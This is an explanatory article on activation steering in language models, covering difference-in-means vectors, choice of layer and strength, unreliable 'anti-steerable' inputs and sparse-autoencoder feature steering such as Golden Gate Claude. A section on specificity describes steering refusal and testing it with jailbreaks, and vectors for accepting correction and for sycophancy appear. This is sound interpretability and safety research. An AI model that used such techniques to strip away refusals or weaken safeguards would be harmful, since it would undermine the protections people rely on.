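# Steering vectors and feature-level steering: how precisely language models can be controlled through their activations

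## Steering a language model by changing its activations

Activation steering controls a language model by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Usually, a researcher takes a list of numbers that represents some behaviour, such as politeness or refusal, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the activations while the model is generating text. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. The method dates from 2022 and takes little compute to apply. More selective versions have since appeared, which act on labelled directions, single neurons or directions learned by training, but researchers disagree about whether these control a model any better.

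### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an ID number in the model's vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) uses 1777 for "cat" as an example. A lookup table turns the ID into a list of numbers, called a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest GPT-2, 96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens' vectors into the current token's vector, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It selects one, appends it to the text and runs again.

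An activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the vector as a residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in the smallest GPT-2) and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

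Steering works by making one more addition to that sum. With $h_{l,t}$ for the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, the edit is

$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The run then continues as usual. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour. Later layers process the added vector exactly as they process what earlier layers wrote, and attention carries its effects to later tokens, so an edit at one layer, even at one token, can shape a whole reply. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. They also saw hints that some components do remove it, so a steering vector may not reach the last layer intact.

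### Concepts as directions

None of this explains why adding a vector should produce politeness and not gibberish. Adding numbers to roughly chosen memory locations would wreck most programs, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the expanded version of a 2023 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, remarks. The standard explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space and the strength of the concept as length along that direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a weighted sum,

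$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the picture of a set of sliders, one along each direction. Adding $\alpha w_1$ to this sum raises $x_1$ by $\alpha$ and leaves the other terms alone, which is all that steering is supposed to do. The idea is older than today's language models. In the word vectors of 2013, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen".

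*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Steering only requires the concept being steered to have a linear direction, but the weak version doesn't guarantee this for any particular concept. Finding a direction for sentiment in one model is not evidence that the same model has one for honesty, or that another model has one for sentiment.

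The choice of concept also matters. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from an activation, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. They reached 99% when the researchers used the labels "my piece" and "your piece" instead. The model had a clean direction for whose piece it was, although a person would have labelled the colour first.

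A probe may detect a concept along a direction even if adding a vector in that direction doesn't produce the concept in the output. One line of theory, which the survey calls the causal version of the hypothesis, connects detection and steering mathematically, but its proofs apply only to the last layer. Researchers usually steer in the middle of the model, where they have to test case by case whether an added vector changes the concept.

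### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition, and they demonstrated it by training a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were often present together, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. It represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon, when each concept was absent 90% of the time.

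Superposition causes interference, in which one active concept looks like a faint trace of others. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. An ordinary activation with the first concept at strength 1 shifts the reading of the second by 0.1, which the model can ignore. Steering along the first at strength 10 shifts the reading of the second by 1, as much as if the second concept were active at ordinary strength. Superposition works because few concepts are active at once, and a large steering vector may well push the model outside the range where interference is small enough to ignore.

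Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) showed in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active at a time, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all of them and read each one with a linear probe, up to a small error. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. Storing more concepts therefore takes few extra dimensions, but doubling the number active together roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

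Their proof also distinguishes the direction that writes a concept into the activation from the direction that reads it out. Concepts interfere when one's writing direction overlaps with another's reading direction. Two writing directions can overlap heavily without causing interference, which is a reason to be cautious about the common shortcut of using the angle between two steering vectors to infer whether one will disturb the other.

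Superposition also makes the right vector harder to find. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) explain in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* that a vector estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up whatever else varies with the target. If the polite examples used to estimate a politeness vector are also longer and more formal, the vector will also encode length and formality.

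A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope of pulling overlapping concepts apart. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a direction and usually a label describing when it is active, and feature steering means adding that direction or fixing the feature's value. (Many papers also use "feature" for the underlying concept itself, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

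### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Steering competes with two established ways of changing what a model does.

| | What it changes | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Room in the context window on every run | The ordinary text interface |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Training examples and gradient computation | The weights, or a service that trains them |
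| Steering | The activations during a run | Examples for the vector, then a search for a layer and a strength | The activations |

The clearest advantage of steering over prompting is its adjustable strength. A prompt can ask for "more" politeness, but it has no explicit mechanism for increasing a behaviour by degrees, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. Steering is mainly attractive over fine-tuning because the simplest vectors need no training. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* claims that steering might also reach abilities that no prompt can. Its example is a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model would rightly treat eloquent mathematics as improbable, whatever the prompt, but editing its activations might switch on both skills together. This is a thought experiment, and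 the paper's tests do not establish that it would work. The paper also says that steering is unlikely to teach a model a new skill, which fine-tuning can do. The need for access to activations is an obstacle in practice, since companies that sell models through a text interface do not normally expose them.

The three methods also combine. A developer can fine-tune a model, prompt it and steer it in the same run.

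### Four tests of good control

Efficacy is how strongly an intervention produces the intended behaviour. Most early work measured little else.

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes only what it was meant to change, without side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) break specificity into three checks. Their main example is steering a model to reduce mistaken refusals, which occur when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The general check tests whether the steered model still writes fluently and answers maths and knowledge questions correctly. The control check tests the most closely related behaviour, which in this example is whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. The robustness check repeats that request with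 a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. The steering methods they tried largely passed the first two checks and failed the third.

A steering vector is reliable if its effect holds from one input to the next. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that, on many datasets, steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way for a large share of inputs, in many cases almost half. The paper calls these inputs anti-steerable. A vector that helps on 60% of inputs and hurts on 40% can still have a good average effect, so a developer who checks only the average can miss these failures.

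As a test of control, interpretability requires that a person can correctly predict what an edit will do, which is stricter than having a label for it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) notes that researchers usually describe a steering vector's effect by the data they built it from, which describes what went into the vector rather than what it does. The paper tries to improve on this by generating example texts from the vector itself. An LLM judge, a language model that scores experimental outputs, then reads eight of these texts and picks the vector's concept from ten candidates. This is a fair test of whether the texts reveal the topic, but not of whether anyone could have predicted the side effects or the inputs on which the vector backfires.

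In experiments by Yang and colleagues, efficacy and side effects generally rose together as steering strength increased, so an efficacy score means little without a measurement of side effects at the same strength.

### From single sentences to selective methods

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vector" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, with a narrower meaning than it has now. They froze the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model output one particular sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle of the model, where vectors added at layer 6 scored 100 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Vectors added at the token embeddings scored 34, and those added just before the output scored 7.

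Each of those vectors encoded a single sentence, so they could not be used to control behaviour in general. To steer more generally, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 positive review sentences, did the same for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences. The output could change unevenly as the strength increased. In one example, "the taste is excellent!" was unchanged at strengths 0.5 and 1, became a repetitive loop about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

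In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed how to compute a steering vector without gradient descent. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and adds the scaled difference to the activations of a new run. With that vector, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* reports that a "wedding" vector, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

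On harder tasks, the early experiments already showed a trade-off between steering's effectiveness and its side effects. Steering succeeded 40% of the time at continuing a positive film review in a negative tone, compared with 27% for prompting and 21% for the unmodified model. But it also raised perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, from 17 to 29, while prompting left it near 18.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., 2024) then replaced the single pair of prompts with an average over many pairs of examples, and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Researchers now compare the selective methods against this simple vector.

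Superposition is the reason for trying those methods. If an averaged vector also carries other concepts, then a direction that carries fewer of them, or an edit to a smaller part of the model, should give more precise control. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features steered worse than the averaged vector and that prompting beat both. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still found no steering method that was more effective than prompting without adding side effects. Both benchmarks used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Neither measured whether a person could have predicted what an edit would do, which is much of what labelled features are supposed to offer.

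## Computing a steering vector from contrasting examples

The simplest steering vector is the difference between two averages. A researcher runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't, and records an activation from each run. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation over the first group and $\mu^-$ the average over the second, the difference-in-means vector is

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

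Rimsky and colleagues report that computing a vector for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, takes under five minutes on a single GPU. The hard part is choosing the examples, the activations to record, the layer and the strength. A poor choice of any of these can result in a vector that has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

### Writing the examples

Contrastive activation addition, the method of Rimsky and colleagues, starts from multiple-choice questions. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers (A) yes and (B) no. The researchers append one answer letter to make the positive example and the other letter to make the negative one, then record the activation at the letter. The text before the letter is the same in both runs, so its influence should mostly cancel. With $N$ questions $x_i$, answers $y_i^+$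 and $y_i^-$, and $h_l$ for the activation at layer $l$, the vector is

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_l(x_i, y_i^+) - h_l(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

Averaging the differences between pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one group's average from the other's, as Braun notes, so it doesn't matter which positive example is paired with which negative. Pairing helps because it forces the two groups to match in everything except the behaviour. If the desired answer were always labelled (A), the vector would partly encode the letter A, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) assigned the letters at random in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

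To see how many pairs a stable vector needs, Braun drew subsets from 500 pairs in each of 36 datasets and compared each subset's vector with the one from all 500, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Once a vector is stable, more pairs of the same kind would barely change it, so adding them would not correct a flaw that the examples share.

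### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and represents formality along (1, 0) and business topic along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. A developer who wants a formality vector collects formal business letters, whose activations average (3.2, 1.6), and casual chats, whose activations average (0, 0). The difference-in-means vector is

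$$v = (3.2,\ 1.6) = 2 \times (1,\ 0) + 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

The steering vector contains two units of formality and two units of business, and it points exactly halfway between the two directions, about 27 degrees from each. If the developer adds it at strength 0.5 to a chat about a birthday party, the chat gains one unit of each and may sound like a business memo.

This makes the method coarse. Collecting more letters of the same kind doesn't help, because their average only gets closer to (3.2, 1.6). A better contrast would be casual messages about business, which would average $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting that from the letters' average leaves (2, 0), which is pure formality. But the developer has to notice that topic is the problem, and real texts differ in many more than two ways.

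### Which activations to record

The usual recipe reads activations from text that already shows the behaviour. In July 2026, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested whether this is the best place to look. They used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for several kinds of behaviour, such as mentioning coffee, writing in an emoji-heavy style, refusing, or giving nonsensical answers. They kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied the text and the token positions from which they computed it. An output counted as a success only if an LLM judge found both the intended behaviour and readable text. The average success rates were:

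| Text the model reads | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a steering vector is the activation at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the instruction and just before it responds. This source contains no example of the behaviour. Answers that visibly show the behaviour are the worst source.

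Ye and colleagues conclude that steering vectors work better when they capture what the model is about to do than when they capture text already written. To separate the two, they used tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", which is complete once "small" appears. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. To investigate why vectors from full answers sometimes work, they removed their component along the "about to answer" direction. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points for the vectors averaged over instruction, question and answer.

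The same study describes a better way to choose the negative examples, called tail subtraction. For example, a prompt might tell the model to write about dogs, give some examples, and stop mid-sentence just before the word "dog". The researchers record the activation at that point, then subtract the activation they get when the prompt contains only its tail, meaning the final question and unfinished sentence. With averaged vectors on Gemma 2 9B, success was 0.29 with no subtraction, 0.60 with ordinary negative examples and 0.86 with tail subtraction. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models. In the worked example, the tail corresponds to a casual message about business, which shares everything with the positive example except the property the developer wants.

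These scores are the best that each method reached over a grid of layers and strengths, so a developer who has to pick one setting in advance should expect lower scores. The ranking of the main sources held when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions. But it is hard to reconcile with *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven ways of writing the prompts, some of which read the activation just before the answer, and found no clear winner. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86, yet performed about equally well. That study scored multiple-choice answers at one fixed layer, while Ye and colleagues scored free text and searched for the best layer, so their newer result is probably the better guide for anyone who wants to steer free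 text.

### Choosing the layer and the token positions

Rimsky and colleagues tested the vector at every layer, adding and subtracting it at strength 1. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. For refusal, the positive and negative activations separated into two clusters quite suddenly at layer 10. Results like these led researchers to steer at the middle layers by default.

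Steering at the middle layer fails for factual concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which token it would produce. Each layer's score is the share of prompts for which the top token is the correct answer. On Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five types of question tested, including arithmetic and geography. Steering at the middle layer had no effect, while steering at layer 22 changed answers from London to Paris. The model did hold some of the information earlier, as a small trained network could recover over 90% of the answers to sequence questions (such as the next day of the week) from layer 5. But the information was not yet in a form that adding a vector could push towards the output.

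The score also predicts which concepts a difference-in-means vector can steer at all. Across 24 concepts, the score's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect in each of five models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Steering towards concepts related to odd and even numbers, whose scores were near zero, typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. All of these tasks have one-token answers, so the score may not help much with politeness, which no single token expresses. For refusal, Billa found that the middle layer worked fine.

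Steering at a poorly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all, as Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TopoSteer*. Their method scores layers without test runs. For each layer, it treats the difference between the activations of each contrasting pair as a point, and measures the points' spread by the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects them all.

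The best layer to steer varies from input to input. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that it was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed choice in Llama 2 7B, and 6.5 layers away in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using each input's own best layer improved steering by 55% on average, but this is an upper limit, since a developer would have to predict the best layer for each new input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering several layers at once, even with strong fixed sets of layers, left some combinations of model and behaviour below their unsteered baseline.

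Researchers also have to decide which tokens to steer. The earlier activation addition method added its vector at the start of the prompt, whereas Rimsky and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply.

### Choosing the strength

Too little strength does nothing and too much ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) explain why in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. If $p_0(z)$ is the token's probability without steering, a difference-in-means vector at strength $\alpha$ changes it to

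$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the tokens the model is currently likely to produce. That average rises with $\alpha$, so most tokens gain probability at first and then lose it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

Suppose an email can end with "Regards", "Thanks" or "Cheers", with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and that a formality vector gives them $M$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At strength 1 the probabilities become 34%, 38% and 28%, a reasonable mix for a slightly formal writer. At strength 3 they are 86%, 13% and 1%. The probability of "Thanks" rises and then falls, even though it is more formal than "Cheers". In a whole reply, the same process concentrates probability on a few words, which fits the repetitive text that people see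 at high strengths. The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on $p_0$, and so on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input. The proof assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, which isn't true of real language, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted pattern in tests on eleven language models.

In practice, people choose a steering strength by testing values on held-out prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tests values between −2 and 2 and takes the largest one before the behaviour stops increasing. This rule considers only efficacy. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) instead aims for an added vector about 15% as long as the activation. A relative measure transfers better between models because the lengths of both vectors vary with the model and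 the layer, so a strength of 2 can be a small change in one case and a large change in another.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) describes a more careful procedure that uses one set of examples to build the vector, a second to choose the layer, and a third to test the result. Raj then picks the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on three general benchmarks. The limit applies to the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that loss. Finally, Raj tests the chosen layer and strength once on new questions.

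Across four models and seven behaviours, the behavioural effects carried over to new data very well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of the frozen settings both changed the behaviour and kept the loss of accuracy within one percentage point. The share was 72.7% with a three-point limit and 76.8% with a five-point limit. Statistical noise may explain part of the poor result at one point. If steering flipped 5% of 1,500 answers evenly in both directions, the true loss would be zero, but the pessimistic estimate would be about 1.1 points. The three-point result is more informative, and more than a quarter of the settings still failed at that limit on new data.

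Many published results come from a looser procedure. Rimsky and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on the held-out test questions, which probably inflates their results slightly. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the answer that accepts human correction from 0.57 to 0.83. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

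### Adding, projecting out and rotating

Addition gives every activation the same push, however much of the behaviour is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, since the strength alone doesn't determine how much of the behaviour the model ends up with. Two common alternatives take the current activation into account. Let $u$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Projecting out removes whatever part of the activation lies along $u$:

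$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Rotating turns the activation towards $u$ and keeps its length $r$ the same:

$$h \leftarrow r\left(\gamma u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\, w\right),$$

where $w$ is the unit direction of the part of $h$ perpendicular to $u$, and $\gamma$ is the cosine of the final angle between the activation and $u$. At $\gamma = 1$ the activation points exactly along the steering vector.

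Take the mixed vector from the worked example and apply each edit to a formal letter of condolence, with an activation of (2, 0):

| Edit | Result | Formality | Business | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Add $v$ at strength 0.5 | (3.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Project out $v$ | (0.4, −0.8) | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Rotate fully onto $v$ | (1.8, 0.9) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |

Changing the type of edit can't fix a "formality" vector that also encodes the business topic. Projecting the vector out removes only half the formality and pushes the business topic below zero. Rotating the activation towards it makes the letter less formal than it was, because rotation keeps the activation's length fixed and part of that length now represents the business topic.

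Even with the same vector, the edits differ in how they affect the rest of the activation. Supporters of rotation argue that a concept lies in an activation's angle, and that changing the length only produces activations unlike those the model normally handles. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested both claims in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They confirmed the claim about angle for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, and probes given only the length did little better than chance.

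The experiments did not support the claim about length. When the researchers matched the final angles of the two methods at each token, addition produced lower perplexity than rotation at high strengths and kept more of the model's general knowledge. Rescaling activations to their original length after ordinary addition made little difference. The researchers then rotated activations to $\gamma = 0.7$ and made them 20% longer, which cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

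Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation leaves too little room for the rest of the context, which the formula makes plausible. At $\gamma = 0.7$, the part of the activation perpendicular to the steering vector can be only $\sqrt{1-0.49} \approx 0.71$ of the activation's original length. Increasing the activation's total length by 20% raises that to 0.86. Addition doesn't shrink the perpendicular part. Rotation did get the highest task scores at moderate strengths, but the evidence gives no general reason to abandon addition. All the tests steered at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model.

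### How often steering backfires

Tan and colleagues measured each input's steerability using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. They subtracted the other answer's logit from the desired answer's, plotted the difference against steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line whose slope is the steerability. If the slope is negative, the input is anti-steerable, meaning that steering shifts the model away from the desired answer.

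Some of the variation between inputs came from irrelevant details. On certain datasets, steering worked much better when the desired answer was (B) or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the examples. The vectors also worked on new prompts, but with weaker effects on average, and they worked best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. This limits their usefulness, because people mostly want to steer models towards things the models don't already do.

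A year later, Braun and colleagues found that steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of inputs across 36 datasets, from 3% on the best dataset to 50%, no better than chance, on the worst. These figures include even very small shifts, so they overstate how often the model's answer changes for the worse.

Both studies used Llama 2 7B, and Tan and colleagues also tested one Qwen model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. On three of their four tasks, the vector pointed the wrong way at most layers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they built each vector from only 20 pairs, while Braun's thesis found that most datasets need about 150 for a stable one. They also judged behaviour only by the first token of the reply, for example whether it was "Great".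 The newer models may be no less steerable than the old ones, but these results don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

### What predicts failure

A developer can check the training activations for signs of unreliable steering before using the vector. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each pair of examples to the final vector, which is the average of those differences. Steering had larger effects, and less often had the opposite of the intended effect, when most of the differences pointed in a similar direction. The average represented the individual differences poorly when they pointed in many directions.

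The other check is how well the two groups separate along the vector. For an activation $h$, with $\mu$ for the midpoint between the two group averages, Braun computes

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,(h-\mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which places the negative average at −1 and the positive average at 1. In datasets that steer well, the activations cluster tightly around those two points. In datasets that steer badly, the groups overlap. The discriminability index $d'$ summarises this as the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Since the averages are 2 apart on this scale, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a $d'$ of 1 and a great deal.

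Both checks help a developer predict which behaviours are likely to steer well, but not which inputs will go wrong. They also don't show that the vector represents what the developer thinks it does. In the worked example, if every formal letter is about business and every chat is about something else, the differences will point in similar directions and the groups will separate cleanly, but the vector will capture business content as well as formality.

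Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to a small part of the vector. They measured how much the model's behaviour changes when the vector shifts slightly in each direction, and found a few "sharp" directions in which tiny shifts cause large changes that differ from input to input. The vector's component along these directions accounts for 1 to 5% of its squared length. In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, steering with that component alone moved between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way.

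The remedy is to project the sharp directions out of the vector before using it, which takes about 40 seconds of extra computation per layer and barely changes the vector's direction. The cleaned vector worked better than the original in free text in all 25 conditions tested. However, cleaning barely changed the results on the first token, and Tan and Braun measured their reversal rates on a single answer token. The correction therefore seems worth trying for longer replies, but it may do little to reduce the reversals they found.

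## Steering with one sparse autoencoder feature

The formality vector in the worked example also encoded business content, because the formal and casual examples differed in both. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a developer can skip the examples, look up a feature labelled "formal writing" in the SAE's dictionary, and steer with that feature's direction alone. Training an SAE takes far more computation than averaging activations, but researchers have published trained SAEs for several open models. Choosing the feature is difficult because a label can accurately describe when a feature is active but not what happens when someone turns it up.

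### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder reads the activation $h$ and gives each feature $i$ a value,

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the direction that reads the feature, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its value, plus another learned constant $b_0$:

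$$\hat h = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Steering uses the decoder direction $d_i$, which writes the feature into the activation. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most values to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ closes a loophole: without it, training could halve every value and double the length of every direction, which would cut the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, describe two of them: Top-K SAEs keep only the $K$ largest values, and JumpReLU SAEs set a value to zero if it falls below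 a learned threshold.

This loss does not reward features for changing the model's output in a useful way. The reconstruction is also imperfect. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is reconstruction error, and anyone who edits the features has to decide what to do with it.

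### Adding a feature or fixing its value

The simpler method treats the feature as an ordinary steering vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i.$$

The scale $m_i$ is often the feature's highest activation on ordinary text, so $\alpha = 1$ adds the feature at that strength.

The other method, called clamping, fixes the feature's value at a chosen number $c$. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the reconstruction and the error, $h = \hat h + \varepsilon$. They replaced $f_i(h)$ with $c$ in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the model continue from there. Everything except one feature stays the same, so the edit simplifies to

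$$h \leftarrow h + (c - f_i(h))\, d_i.$$

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that depends on the feature's existing value at each token. Suppose a developer clamps formality at 2. The birthday chat from the worked example has none, so it gains two units. The letter of condolence already has two, so it doesn't change, whereas adding two units would have taken it to four. Setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off, and a negative $c$ pushes away from it, even though the encoder never produces negative values.

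If the model receives only the edited reconstruction, without the SAE's error added back, it loses everything the SAE failed to capture, even when the feature's value hasn't changed. The steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) omits the error term, so some of the damage to the text in such a set-up may come from the SAE rather than from changing the feature.

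### The worked example with a clean feature

If the SAE has learned the formality direction perfectly, then $d = (1, 0)$, and adding two units of it to the birthday chat moves the activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The difference-in-means vector at strength 1 would have added the same two units of formality, but also two units of business, which steering with the feature avoids.

The business reading still rises. If a later layer detects business by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), it now reads

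$$(2,\ 0) \cdot (0.6,\ 0.8) = 1.2,$$

because the two directions overlap. The difference-in-means vector would have raised the reading by 3.2, so the feature has removed well over half of the side effect, but a chat about a birthday party may still sound slightly like office correspondence.

A reader that uses the direction (0, 1.25) could avoid this, because it gives 1 for a unit of business and 0 for a unit of formality. This works because the example has only two concepts in two dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, no set of linear readers can cancel all of the interference, so even a perfect feature has side effects if the steering is strong enough.

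### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Feature steering became widely known in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature in the largest SAE was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to text about the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model identified itself as the bridge.

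Anthropic then let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (Anthropic, 2024), the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The edit was precise in that it changed a single feature, but the steered model mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions, whether or not it was relevant.

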